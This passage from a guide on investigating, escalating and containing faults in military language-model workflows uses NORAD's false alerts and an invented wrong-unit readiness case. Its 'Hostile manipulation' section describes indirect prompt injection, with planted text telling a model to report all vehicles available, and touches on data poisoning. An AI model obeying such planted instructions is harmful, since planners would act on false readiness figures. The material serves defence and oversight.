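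The isolated copy matters because a reproduced fault can do real harm. NORAD reproduced its error on the live system, and bomber crews responded. Officers told Senator Hart, in a briefing described by the National Security Archive, that NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before its false alert of November 1979, but the request failed for lack of funds. A separate test centre, which cost $16 million, began work on 29 September 1980, nearly four months too late for the June investigation.

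TM-50H tells engineers to log all inputs and outputs, but its sample code for stopping a failed chain keeps raw data out of the failure log. This is good for security because many people may be able to read that log, but the full inputs then need a separate, protected store that both owners can open.

Changing one factor at a time is slow, and a technical owner under pressure may replace the prompt, update the model and reload the data together. If the next summary is right, he does not know which change helped, or whether the fault just did not recur. NORAD's switch to a completely different computer was a sensible way to protect the warning system, but a good result on the backup could not show which part of the original computer had failed.

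In the NORAD case, the trigger was the failing circuit. The root cause was the use of attack-warning messages as line tests, with no check that the outgoing numbers were right. Two other conditions contributed. NORAD could not see what it was sending, and SAC's duty officer was instructed to alert the crews at any indication of attack. After the incidents, SAC changed that instruction so that, under most conditions, the officer first compares NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors.

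Investigators will also find defects that have nothing to do with the fault. An audit of more than 400 NORAD circuits found wiring errors, which technicians corrected, but Hart and Goldwater do not link them to the false warnings. In a language-model workflow, the equivalent might be an untidy prompt or an old software library. Correcting such defects is fine, but the technical owner should show that a defect can produce the bad output before calling it the cause.

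### When the fault will not reproduce

Language models often have faults that disappear on the second run, and the older NORAD system had the same problem. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the statement in a July 1980 memo that NORAD "has been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests". The cause of the November 1979 alert was even harder to trace. According to GAO, someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning computers. But in March 1980 NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both were to blame, and he later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the exact failure.

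The technical owner should first check that the test repeats the original conditions. The test may use newer records, a different model version or a different temperature setting. The time of day can also matter if the workflow runs at night while another program is updating the database.

Even if the conditions match, a few clean runs prove little, for the same reason a small quality sample does. A fault that appears in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. For a fault that appears in 20% of runs, 14 are enough. These figures hold only if the runs are independent, which they would not be if the fault depends on something absent from all the tests.

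After that, the most useful step is usually to improve recording. The technical owner can have the workflow save every prompt, every set of retrieved records and every model version for the next few weeks, so that the evidence is available if another bad output appears. He should also write down which explanations remain possible and what would distinguish them, and record the cause as "probable" or "unknown" so that later readers don't mistake a guess for a finding.

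A headquarters can reduce the risk without confirming the cause. NORAD's new message checks did not depend on whether the suspected circuit was at fault, which was useful because the Pentagon's task force was not completely certain of that in mid-June. Similarly, in a readiness workflow, recalculating the rates in ordinary code would catch a miscount regardless of its cause, but it would not detect that the wrong records had been used.

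### When the supplier controls the model

Many headquarters use the model through a supplier's service and cannot inspect it, but they can still test it. The technical owner sends the saved input to the same model version, then to an earlier version if it is still available, and then to another company's model. If all of them give 78% from the same records, the records are a more likely cause than the model. If only the newest version does, he can show the supplier that specific difference.

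He will need answers that only the supplier has:

- Which exact version answered the request?
- Did the company change the model, its settings or its content filters between the last good output and the first bad one?
- Does it still have the log for that request, and can it keep it?
- Have other customers reported something similar?

A supplier has little reason to answer quickly unless the contract requires it. Before the workflow enters service, the headquarters should negotiate notice of changes, a period in which old versions remain available, access to logs, and a named engineer with the right clearance. If the supplier will not keep old versions, some faults will be impossible to reproduce after an update, and the functional owner should know this when he accepts the risk.

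A supplier also has an interest in a finding that clears its product, so someone else should check the important results. NORAD's investigation did this well. Ford Aerospace, which had helped write the communications software, worked with NORAD's engineers and concluded that the circuit was the cause. Ford Aerospace also ruled out tarnish on the circuit's pins, and Texas Instruments, the Air Force Academy and a private laboratory in Colorado each examined the tarnish and reached the same conclusion.

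When a system has several suppliers, it can be unclear who has to answer questions about it. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices worked on upgrading NORAD's computers, and only one of the offices was at NORAD. GAO blamed this arrangement for delays and higher costs but did not connect it to the false warnings. Still, a headquarters whose model, data platform and software come from three companies should name one person who can question all three.

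### Hostile manipulation

Most wrong summaries will have ordinary causes, but an attacker could also cause them. An attacker who can write to a source document may not need to break into the workflow. He can plant text in the document that instructs the model to report all vehicles as available. Because the model receives its instructions and the data as one piece of text, it may follow the planted instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, so that its later answers are wrong.

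TM-50H calls for scanning every document before it enters the search collection and having a person examine any that contain language resembling instructions to a model. During an investigation, the technical owner can search the saved input for such language and compare the source records with a backup. He can also plant a harmless instruction in the isolated copy. If the workflow follows the instruction, he has found a weakness, but he has not shown that an attacker used it.

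Security staff should join immediately if any of these things happens:

- The saved input contains text that seems to address the model.
- Nobody can explain a change to the records, the prompt, the software or the permissions.
- An account read or changed data at a time, or from a place, that its owner cannot account for.
- Logs that should exist are missing.
- The errors consistently favour an opponent, for example by overstating the readiness of units near one border.

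They should also review any serious fault that remains unexplained after a few days. Once they join, the technical owner should let them copy the evidence before deleting planted text or closing a suspicious account. The team should discuss the case on a different system, since an intruder may be able to read messages on the affected one.

An accidental fault can still help an attacker. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come before it. Anyone who learns that a missing field makes a workflow select the wrong unit could cause the same error on purpose, so the details of an uncorrected fault should go only to people who need them.

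### The invented case: the wrong suspect

The engineer starts with a timeline. The equipment data changed on 5 March. On 6 March he introduced version 3.2 of the workflow, with a prompt that asks for the overall readiness rate in the first sentence instead of at the end. At 09:00 on 14 March he runs the live workflow again for Unit 22 and gets 61%, the correct figure.

The new prompt now looks like the cause. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the new wording makes it state a percentage before it has gone through the vehicles. That percentage could easily be wrong on one run and right on the next. The engineer wants to restore the old prompt.

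Meanwhile, the head of the logistics section has had a second person count the records, and that person also counted 61 mission-capable vehicles out of 100. He has also found one planner who opened the summary but has not used the figure. When he reads the full summary, he sees a broken crane listed among the unit's main concerns. Unit 22 has no cranes, and a counting error would not explain why the summary mentions one.

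The engineer opens the saved input from 05:30. All 50 records in it belong to a different unit, Unit 22 Reserve. Of its vehicles, 39 are mission capable, which is exactly 78%. He then tests both sets of records with both prompts, 20 times each.

| Records | New prompt | Old prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 22 Reserve, as retrieved at 05:30 | 78% in all 20 runs | 78% in all 20 runs |
| Unit 22 | 61% in 19 runs, 62% in one | 61% in all 20 runs |

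The answer depends on the records and hardly at all on the prompt. The single 62% is a small counting error, and one such error in 20 runs is not enough to show that the new prompt is worse. He notes it as a separate problem.

The data steward explains that the fault had disappeared by 09:00 because Unit 22's identification code had arrived by then. Since 5 March, the database has loaded equipment records first and added each unit's identification code later. On most nights all the codes arrive before 05:30, but a few are sometimes late. When the workflow found no records with Unit 22's code, its name-matching step took the closest name among the records that already had codes.

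To confirm this, the engineer works on an isolated copy, with the database restored to its 05:30 state. The name-matching step again picks Unit 22 Reserve. When he adds the missing code and changes nothing else, the step picks Unit 22.

The late code triggered the fault, but the root cause is that the name-matching step accepts a similar name when the code is missing. If the database team only made the codes arrive earlier, the next missing code could bring the fault back. A weak automated check also contributed, because it looked for the right unit name in the summary, and the model had copied that name from the request instead of the records.

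A security officer reviews the access logs. The database team made the 5 March change under an approved request, and no unfamiliar account touched the records or the workflow, so an attack looks unlikely.

If the engineer had restored the old prompt at 09:00, his next test would have given 61%, and he would have had good reason to think he had repaired the workflow. Knowing the real cause also helps him find more errors, because any summary the workflow wrote while a unit's code was missing may describe the wrong unit. He can use the database history to list those summaries.

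## Escalating to the central governance authority

Escalation means sending the central governance authority a report within a set time, usually before anyone knows the cause. The engineer in the invented case traced the false readiness figure to a name-matching step, which he can correct in his own workflow. He has no list of the other workflows that contain the same step and no power over the people who run them, but the authority should have both.

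### What the authority can do that the owners cannot

A wrong readiness summary in one section and a wrong fuel estimate in another look like separate errors to the people who correct them. An office that receives both reports can notice that the two workflows read the same database. In June 1980, officers recognised the missile warnings as false partly by comparing screens at different command posts, which showed different numbers.

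Such comparisons depend on good records. Under USAREUR-AF's TM-40H, an engineer sends a design document to C2DAO, the command's central authority, before a workflow enters service. The engineer then registers the workflow in a central portal, listing its data steward and a point of contact, so C2DAO knows whom to warn. The registration does not list the workflow's components, so someone trying to find every workflow that uses a particular prompt template would have to read the design documents one by one.

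An owner can stop only his own workflow, but the authority can also order a stop to someone else's. This helps when another section keeps using a faulty tool because it has no replacement.

Suppliers are more likely to respond to the authority than to a single engineer, because the authority can ask on behalf of every affected workflow and withhold approval for the next one. This works best if the contract already grants access. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) recommends, but does not require, that contracts consider access to data, algorithms and models throughout a product's life.

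In the United States, a supplier may also need official approval before it repairs a model. *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) quotes a White House statement on NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026. According to the statement, the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that nobody "can disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. If agencies apply this to routine corrections, a supplier that finds a fault in its model will need an official who can approve the change quickly.

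The authority's last power is to accept, attach conditions to, or refuse the risk that remains after a repair when that risk extends beyond one unit. The head of a logistics section can decide that an occasional small error is tolerable in his own morning briefing, but he cannot decide this for a neighbouring headquarters that copies his figures into its movement orders.

### The draft manual's four levels

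TM-40H sorts incidents into four levels, each with a response time and a list of people to tell.

| Level | Condition | Response time | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, critical | Breach of operations security, or output shared outside the authorised boundary | Immediate | C2DAO, unit commander, G6 (the staff section for communications and computers) |
| P2, high | A significant factual error in output that someone has already used | 2 hours | C2DAO, workflow owner, data steward |
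| P3, medium | Too many failed automated checks, in output that nobody has used yet | 8 hours | Workflow owner, data steward |
| P4, low | Failed checks in one run, where the software flagged the output and nobody has used it | 48 hours | Workflow owner |

With fixed time limits, a duty officer doesn't have to argue about whether a fault is worth a phone call. But the table does not show when the time starts, or whether the limit applies to notifying people or to starting work. A headquarters that adopts the scheme should settle both points in writing. The safest choice is to count from when the user sends the report and to require every recipient to be notified within the limit.

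This scheme treats a leak as more urgent than a factual error, whatever the error might cause. If a workflow sends an accurate list of broken trucks to an unauthorised office, the unit commander must be told immediately. If it overstates the number of trucks available for tonight's convoy and planners use the figure, the error must be reported within two hours, and the commander is not on the list of people to notify. Leaks deserve urgency because nobody can undo one and more people may read the material with every hour, whereas a phone call can often correct a wrong figure. But if the convoy leaves in 90 minutes, a warning after two hours comes too late. It would be better to require a warning about an error before the next decision that relies on the output, and within two hours at the latest.

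The false summary for Unit 22 doesn't fit the scheme well. P3 and P4 cover outputs that fail automated checks, and this one passed them. It would count as P2 if a planner had used the figure and the error were significant. If the analyst caught it in time, no level clearly applies, even though an error the software misses is more worrying than a blank field it flags.

A significant error would also go to the same three recipients whatever the workflow is for, from supply reports to targeting. But a workflow that supports intelligence analysis needs coordination with the intelligence staff before C2DAO approves it, and one that supports targeting needs legal review and written authorisation from the combatant commander. The people who had to agree to a use should also be told about serious faults in it.

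### How a recurring minor fault stays unseen

The entries for P3 and P4 incidents do not list C2DAO. Suppose six workflows share a component that spoils two summaries a week in each workflow, and the automated checks flag every one. Each spoiled summary is a P4 incident, so each workflow owner hears about two a week and may reasonably think little of it, although the six workflows together produce about 50 a month.

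C2DAO would get some information by other routes. A reviewer can mark an output as "quarantined" if it may contain a serious error or a security breach, and C2DAO must then be among the first to know. It also receives review figures every month. However, the manual's thresholds for reviewing a workflow's prompts allow many failures. One is a rejection rate above 15% over 30 days, and another is an average pass rate below 90% in the automated checks over seven days. A workflow that writes 40 summaries a day could have 180 rejected in 30 days without crossing the first threshold. If all six workflows write that many, each would have about nine rejected, or 0.7%, and more than 99% of its summaries would pass the automated checks. Those figures would look excellent and would not show that all the failures had the same cause.

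Four explicit triggers, proposed here and not taken from the manual, would close most of these gaps. A fault at any level that meets any of them would go to the authority.

| Trigger | Tell the authority if | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Someone has used the output, may have used it or is about to | Before the next decision that relies on it, and within 2 hours |
| Recurrence | The same kind of fault appears three times in seven days, or returns after a repair | Within 8 hours of the latest case |
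| Shared component | The suspected model, prompt, data source or software also serves another workflow | Within 2 hours of the suspicion |
| Unknown cause | The owners still cannot explain the fault after one working day | By the end of that day |

If reviewers in the invented case had reported each of the 13 summaries they corrected, the third report would probably have met the recurrence trigger by 8 March, six days before the analyst's report.

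Suspicion of a fault in a shared component is enough reason to escalate, because waiting for proof that the model is at fault leaves every other workflow on that model exposed. The trigger for unknown causes covers even faults that seem harmless, because until someone understands the cause, nobody can tell which other outputs are wrong or rule out tampering.

### Why notification comes before a finished investigation

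After a critical (P1) incident, TM-40H tells staff to take the workflow offline and quarantine its output, then notify C2DAO and the chain of command: "Do not wait to fully investigate before notifying." The manual gives this instruction only for P1 incidents, but the reasons for it apply equally to factual errors.

The main reason to give notice early is that other people keep working during the investigation. If the investigation takes three days and another workflow with the same fault produces 60 summaries a day, someone will later have to check 180 more summaries. An early notice would not tell that workflow's owner what to repair, but the owner could have reviewers count the key figures by hand.

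Evidence can also disappear, since a supplier may delete its request logs after a few days and a database team may overwrite old copies. The authority can order staff to keep these records and ask the supplier to do the same, but only if it knows about the incident. It may already have a report from another section that explains the fault.

An early explanation can also be wrong. At 09:00 on the day of the report, the engineer in the invented case had good reason to blame his new prompt. If the functional owner had waited for an explanation, he might have sent the authority that one. That would have been less useful than reporting the cause as unknown, because the authority's staff could have spent the morning looking for other workflows with similar prompts.

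A first notice therefore needs only a few lines:

- what the output contains and what the user expected
- who may have relied on it
- what the owners suspect, marked as a suspicion
- when they will send the next update

Some notices will be mistaken, because the user miscounted or the unit really did lose half its trucks overnight. The owner can withdraw such a notice with a one-line message. The owner should still send a notice if an engineer has already repaired the fault, since repairing one workflow does not repair the others.

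### Overload, delay and blame

A central authority that receives reports of every fault may overlook the serious ones. The British Army raised a related concern in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on how defence organisations are applying JSP 936. It wanted careful planning of AI use but warned that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic". Hiring more staff is not an easy solution because, according to the same report, the organisations' most significant shared challenge is finding enough suitably qualified people.

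The objection is right about a system that notifies the central authority of every faulty output. If the authority oversees 30 workflows and each produces two faulty outputs a day, it receives 60 notices a day. At ten minutes each, reading and sorting them takes ten hours.

Triggers reduce the number of notices the authority receives, but how much depends on the ordinary error rate. If a given kind of fault occurs at random in each workflow, once a week on average, the chance of three or more in a week is about 8%. Thirty workflows would then set off the recurrence trigger two or three times a week by chance alone, which is manageable. If the average is two a week, the chance rises to 32%, and the authority gets about ten such notices a week. A workflow with many known errors therefore needs a higher threshold or, preferably, fewer errors.

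Reports that don't meet an escalation trigger can go into a weekly list that software sorts by component and type of fault. The authority should record how long each notice waits and whether anyone acted on it. If staff act on only one notice in 50, the triggers probably need tightening. Staff can't use that rate to find faults the triggers miss, so the authority also needs to check how it first heard of each serious fault.

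Escalation can also delay the people trying to contain a fault. This delay is mostly avoidable if the functional owner writes the notice while the technical owner keeps working, and if both understand that they can warn planners or stop their own workflow without waiting for permission.

A delay in restarting the workflow is more serious. After a critical incident, TM-40H requires C2DAO's approval before the workflow goes back into production. If nobody at the authority can decide at night, a unit may have to do without its summaries until morning, and next time it may prefer not to report. The authority needs a duty officer with the power to decide.

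Owners may also reasonably worry that a notice will count against them, because the office that receives it can withdraw their workflow. The 15% threshold adds to the problem, because a reviewer who wants to spare a colleague a formal review can mark a doubtful summary "approved with notes", which does not count as a rejection.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive requires defence organisations to make people of any rank feel safe to discuss possible problems with an AI system. Staff will judge whether it is safe by what happens to the first person who reports an embarrassing fault. An authority can help by never ranking sections by the number of notices they send, and by treating concealment more severely than error.

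These replies address the owners' fears but not the authority's own interests. An office that approved a workflow may be slow to conclude that the approval was a mistake. A copy of every serious notice could go to someone outside the approval chain, such as an inspector general, who can ask what the authority did about it.

### Who has this role in the United States and Britain

None of the main arrangements in the two countries combines all the powers described above with clear reporting times in an approved public rule.

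| Office | Covers | Role in an incident | Reporting times |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2DAO | One US Army headquarters | Receives P1 and P2 notices, and approves a return to production after a critical incident | Immediate or 2 hours, in a draft manual |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | The US defence department | Oversees Maven and publishes a toolkit for project teams | None in the toolkit |
| Responsible AI Senior Officer | One British defence organisation, such as the Army | Makes sure that a route for escalation exists | None in JSP 936 |
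| Responsible AI officer, proposed by CSET | One military unit | Records incidents and reports them to a higher authority | None in the proposal |

C2DAO is the closest thing to a central governance authority, but it covers only one command. TM-40H's incident table lists no recipient outside that command, so reports of a fault in Maven itself could stay in one headquarters while others use the same software. The Chief Digital and AI Office is the obvious next recipient, because the Pentagon gave it oversight of Maven in 2026. Its Responsible AI Toolkit, as published on Tradewind AI, rightly includes questions about who sorts incident reports, who decides on a rollback and who can deactivate a system, but each project team has to supply its own answers.

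In the British system, seventeen organisations, from the Royal Navy to the UK Hydrographic Office, each have a named Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers provide yearly statements of assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's report describes their role as strategic, with no responsibility for technical delivery or direct operational use. Most risks stay at the local level, and the people who run each project escalate the larger ones. A Responsible AI Senior Officer should therefore arrange in advance for someone else to take a call at 05:30 about a false readiness figure.

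JSP 936 also has a scale that rates the ethical risk of a proposed use to determine who may approve the system. Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation, major ones go to defence-wide committees, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The scale resembles severity levels, but it doesn't cover who must be told when a system fails. The directive requires a system operating outside acceptable bounds to be taken out of use until someone reviews it "at the appropriate level", but leaves each organisation to work out who gives the order.

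The unit-level officers that CSET proposes would fill the gap at the lowest level. Their reports would go into a central collection that operators and researchers could search. When CSET published the idea in 2025, the Pentagon was still developing a process for documenting such harms. The British report cites CSET and, based on early examples, calls working-level officers "a model for success". It gives no figures for how many incidents they reported or how quickly, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

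The roles fit together reasonably well. A unit officer could send the notice, a senior officer could make sure the route works, and an office like C2DAO could act on the notice.

### Which American rules apply

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the best-known American policy on military AI, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it does not cover a readiness summary. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the directive also does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They want the Pentagon to add such software to the directive and to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force. The accountability requirement would probably still not apply to a logistics workflow.

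TM-40H names a different source as its main policy authority, an April 2024 memorandum from the Army's chief information officer. According to the manual, this memorandum sets the Army's policy on AI use and requires human involvement. If that is accurate, the memorandum covers decision support, but the manual does not cite it as requiring anyone to report incidents.

A government-wide framework also covered AI in national security until June 2026. The Biden administration issued it in 2024 alongside a memorandum, NSM-25. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the framework banned some uses, identified high-impact uses for closer scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk.

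That framework no longer appears to be in force. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces NSM-25, and the trade news site ExecutiveGov reports that it also rescinds the associated guidance. A headquarters should not rely on the 2024 framework as the source of a duty to report. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the change, writes that the new memorandum has no comparable framework. New rules may follow, because NSPM-11 directs updates to policies on AI management and use, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm also expects a new version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

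It is less clear whether any recent defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending, requires a headquarters to report a false summary. Section 1533 of the act for fiscal year 2026 concerns a Pentagon team that will develop a standard way to assess AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Assessing models is different from requiring such reports. A legal adviser should check the law before the headquarters writes its procedure. The commander can create the duty by order in any case, and existing rules on leaks of classified information apply whether or not AI caused the leak.

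### The invented case: two more workflows

The head of the logistics section notifies the headquarters' data and AI office at 08:35 on 14 March, 40 minutes after the analyst's report. He treats the incident as P2 because he cannot yet rule out that a planner has used the figure. In his notice, he gives the two percentages, lists the cause as unknown, mentions that the equipment data changed on 5 March and promises an update by noon.

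The office has no explanation either, but it follows up on the data change. The database team keeps old copies of the equipment database for ten days, so it is due to delete the copy from 5 March the next day. The office orders the team to keep every copy made since the change. Neither owner could have given that order, and without the copies nobody could reliably work out which units had missing codes on the first few nights.

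At 15:20 the owners report that the name-matching step is the root cause. The office searches its design documents and finds two other workflows that use the same step. Neither workflow's owner has reported a fault.

One of them writes daily fuel summaries for 60 units from the same equipment database, so a late code can cause the same kind of error in its output. Since the change, its reviewers have rejected three of about 540 summaries (0.6%), each because it listed vehicles that the unit does not own. The reviewers assumed each case was an isolated error. Under the proposed recurrence trigger, the third case would have gone to the office.

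The other workflow prepares vehicle lists for convoys. It reads a different database, in which the codes and records arrive together. It has probably not made this mistake so far, but it could if a code were missing.

By 15:45 the office has called both owners and asked them to find every run in which a unit's code was missing. The fuel workflow is due to run again at 04:00, and the convoy planners need a new list that evening.

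## Deciding whether to pause the workflow

By late afternoon on 14 March, the headquarters in the invented case knows why the summary for Unit 22 was wrong. Nobody has repaired the workflow yet, and it will run again at 05:30. A pause, meaning a temporary stop to all or part of a workflow while staff examine a fault, would prevent further wrong summaries. But the planners would still need readiness figures in the morning, and someone would have to produce them by hand. A pause makes sense only if the errors, delays and extra staff hours it causes do less harm than the fault.

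### Types of pause

The table runs roughly from the narrowest pause to the widest. The people and times are suggestions for a workflow like the readiness one.

| Type | Who may order it | Speed | What it leaves exposed | Manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review | Functional owner | From the next batch | Errors in the records, and errors that tired reviewers miss | Reviewers count the key records for every summary |
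| Block one data source | Functional owner or data steward | Under an hour | Faults from other sources, and gaps in the summaries | Staff phone units for the missing data |
| Block one user group | Functional owner | Minutes | Everyone who still has access | Staff write that group's summaries |
| Read-only use | Functional owner or technical owner | Minutes | Readers who believe a wrong figure | Staff enter figures into other systems themselves |
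| Rollback | Functional owner, on the technical owner's advice | An hour or more | Faults that the old version shares | Staff write summaries until the old version is running |
| Complete suspension | Functional owner or central governance authority | Minutes | Summaries already issued, and mistakes in manual work | Staff write every summary |

Extra review lets the workflow keep running, but it can create a backlog. Counting the key records might take 15 minutes a summary, or 10 hours for 40 summaries. Two reviewers with two hours each could check 16, leaving 24 waiting. USAREUR-AF's TM-50H warns that when a system produces output faster than reviewers can process it, human review has in effect stopped. The manual calls for an alert when more than 50 outputs are waiting. If 40 new summaries arrived on the second morning, 64 would be waiting, enough to trigger the alert.

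Blocking a data source can cause a new fault, since a model with too little data is more likely to fabricate details. The technical owner should check that the summaries show what is missing. Blocking a user group works well when a few readers face most of the risk. For example, the functional owner could block the planners who write tonight's movement orders and let the people who prepare the monthly chart continue.

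In read-only use, people can open the output, but the workflow cannot change a database or pass results to other systems. USAREUR-AF's TM-40H warns that workflows with write access to the database can alter live data at scale. If one develops a fault, removing its write access protects every other workflow that reads the same records.

A rollback, a return to an earlier approved version, takes longer than it sounds. Under TM-40H, the engineer saves the faulty version for the investigation, loads the old one and runs it once on current data, and a reviewer has to approve the result before the schedule restarts. The old version can pass that single trial and still have the same fault. In the invented case, it would have passed at 09:00 on 14 March, but it has the same name-matching step and would have failed again on the next night with a late code. A rollback is a good choice only if the evidence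 suggests that the fault came from something that changed between the two versions.

### Who may give the order

TM-40H's procedure for critical incidents begins with taking the workflow offline but does not specify who decides to do so. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, as published by Tradewind AI, leaves the decision to project teams and asks them which situations would lead them to return to an earlier version. Tradewind AI's related page, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, tells teams to set up procedures for disengaging, deactivating or rolling back a system that shows unintended behaviour.

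A workflow should be easy to stop and harder to restart. Any user can stop relying on an output, and a reviewer can hold one back. The functional owner should normally decide on any wider pause, because the owner knows what the planners would lose. If nobody can reach the owner within 15 minutes, the technical owner or a duty officer should be able to suspend the workflow. The central governance authority can order a pause in any workflow, even if its owner objects.

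Giving so many people this power carries a risk, because a mistaken stop can also do harm. A duty officer who suspends a fuel workflow at 03:00 could delay vehicles that leave at 05:00. Requiring the officer to tell the functional owner immediately, and the owner to confirm or change the order within an hour, can limit the harm. For periods when a complete stop would be especially dangerous, the commander can agree in advance on a narrower pause. Anyone who stops a workflow in good faith should have the same protection as someone who reports a suspect output, or people will hesitate when they need to act quickly.

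### The case for a containment plan

In-Q-Tel is a non-profit investment firm that works with American intelligence and defence agencies. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides from the firm, Brennen (2026) argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan describes what to do with the system while people find out why it failed, which she thinks can take weeks because AI systems are so complicated.

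An investigation can take weeks. The slides give no example of this, but in the NORAD case the cause was still not completely certain more than two weeks after the first false missile count. The investigation in the invented case took less than a day, mainly because the workflow had saved its inputs.

Even a short investigation takes hours, and someone has to decide whether to keep the workflow running in the meantime. Without a plan, a functional owner who needs the summaries may argue with an engineer who wants to stop them, while nobody knows whether enough staff are free to write them by hand. The owner and the engineer can settle most of this months in advance.

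Brennen lists nine topics for an incident response policy, including who decides during an incident, how to preserve the affected systems and data, and what to tell people. Another is "surveillance vs. interdiction", the choice between watching a suspected attacker and cutting off their access. Watching may reveal how the attacker got in, but planners would keep receiving figures the attacker may have altered. Security staff can avoid this by moving the planners to manual summaries and keeping the workflow running without anyone relying on it.

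Most plans will deal with ordinary faults. In-Q-Tel analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, and 95% involved no attacker. The true share of attacks may be higher, since victims do not always notice or disclose them.

Staff also need to rehearse the plan. TM-50H requires every system to have a "kill switch", which it defines as a tested procedure for suspending the system at once and returning to the manual process. Staff test it before deployment and once a year after that. The procedure is local, so it does not conflict with Palantir's statement that the company cannot switch off NATO's Maven.

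A rehearsal should include the manual work. Turning off the readiness workflow takes a minute, but writing 40 summaries at 30 minutes each takes 20 staff hours. If work starts at 05:30 and planners need the summaries by 07:30, the section needs ten people. Those people may be out of practice. The Tradewind AI overview lists loss of skill among the risks that teams should monitor. Writing the summaries by hand one day a month would maintain the skill and show how often manual summaries are wrong.

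The headquarters in the invented case wrote this plan before the workflow entered service.

| Question | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Who may suspend the workflow? | Head of the logistics section; the engineer or duty officer if he does not answer within 15 minutes |
| How? | Turn off the schedule, block runs that users start themselves, hold all unapproved summaries |
| Who needs a warning? | Planning staff, anyone else who opened the affected summaries, and the data and AI office |
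| Who does the work by hand? | Ten named people, using last year's template |
| What if fewer are available? | Start with units that move within 48 hours |
| When did staff last practise? | 12 February; it took 2 hours 20 minutes |

### The draft manual's steps for critical incidents

TM-40H gives seven steps for a critical (P1) incident, such as a leak:

1. Take the workflow offline by turning off its schedule and setting its status to "suspended".
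2. Quarantine every output from the period of the incident.
3. Notify C2DAO and the chain of command.
4. Find out whether anyone acted on a quarantined output, and if so, notify the affected command.
5. Preserve all logs from the period, without changing or deleting anything.
6. Find the root cause and document it.
7. Correct the root cause before asking C2DAO to approve a return to production.

The manual has no such list for a significant factual error that has reached operational use (P2), but the same steps would mostly work, with some changes.

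Turning off the schedule prevents the next automatic run, but the engineer still needs to check whether users can start a run themselves and whether another workflow reads the stored summaries.

Quarantine means marking an output so that nobody relies on it while staff examine it. TM-40H tells staff to set the output's review status to "quarantined", but the list of permitted values in an earlier chapter omits that value. If an engineer built the database from that list, the command to set the status could fail during an incident, so it is worth testing beforehand.

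Staff also have to decide how far back the quarantine should go. They may know when a leaked output left the system, but with a factual error they often know only when someone noticed it. The safest starting point is the last time anyone confirmed that the workflow was working properly, or the earliest change that could have caused the fault. In the invented case, that is 5 March, when the equipment data changed, so the quarantine covers about 360 summaries. Most of them are correct, but quarantining them does little harm because planners rarely need last week's readiness figures.

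A quarantine affects only the copy in the system. A figure that a planner has already typed into a movement order stays there. When a decision is imminent, someone should therefore call the planners first, rather than waiting until the fourth step.

### Looking back through earlier outputs

A look-back is a search of outputs already issued for the same fault. Until the owners know the cause, staff can only check summaries one by one, starting with those that support the next decisions. Checking 360 summaries at 10 minutes each would take 60 hours.

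Once the owners know the cause, they can search for the conditions that produce the fault. In the invented case, listing every run with a missing code takes an hour or two and leaves only a few summaries to read.

Such a search finds only errors with that one cause, so the functional owner should also have someone check a random sample of the remaining summaries. If 5% or more of those summaries were wrong, a sample of 60 would have at most about a 5% chance of containing no errors.

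### Thresholds for suspension

The two draft manuals set different limits. TM-40H requires staff to review the workflow immediately and consider taking it offline if invented citations appear in more than 5% of runs. TM-50H counts claims that the source material does not support, and uses a second model to check for them.

| Rate of unsupported content | Response in TM-50H |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
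| 2% to 5% | Investigate the claims and check for recent changes to the source documents |
| 5% to 10% | Notify the senior AI engineer and the functional owner, and increase the human quality sample from 5% to 20% |
| Above 10% | Suspend the service until staff have found and corrected the root cause |

At a rate of 7%, TM-40H would have staff consider suspension, while TM-50H would keep the system running with a larger sample. Some difference is reasonable because ordinary code can count invented citations reliably, but a model that judges whether a claim has support will also make mistakes.

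The larger sample offers only limited protection. Of 40 summaries a day, the inspector would check 8 instead of 2, so 32 would still receive only the usual review. If 7% are wrong, his chance of finding at least one error that day would rise from 14% to 44%. He would also get a better estimate of the error rate.

TM-50H's table also leaves open what the percentage measures. Suppose each summary makes 12 claims, and half of the summaries contain one unsupported claim. The rate is 50% if staff count summaries, which requires suspension, and about 4% if they count claims, which requires only an investigation. The period over which staff calculate the rate also matters. If a workflow writes 40 summaries a day and has a long-run rate of 5%, its daily rate will exceed 10% by chance on about one day in 20, so a daily limit would cause about one false alarm a month.

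Neither measure would detect the fault in the invented case. The model accurately summarised the records it received, so both rates could be zero even though 5% of the summaries were wrong.

Some faults justify suspension the first time they happen. TM-40H allows only a human reviewer to authorise an output for operational use. If a workflow authorises its own output, staff must take the workflow offline immediately and report it to C2DAO, even if every figure is correct.

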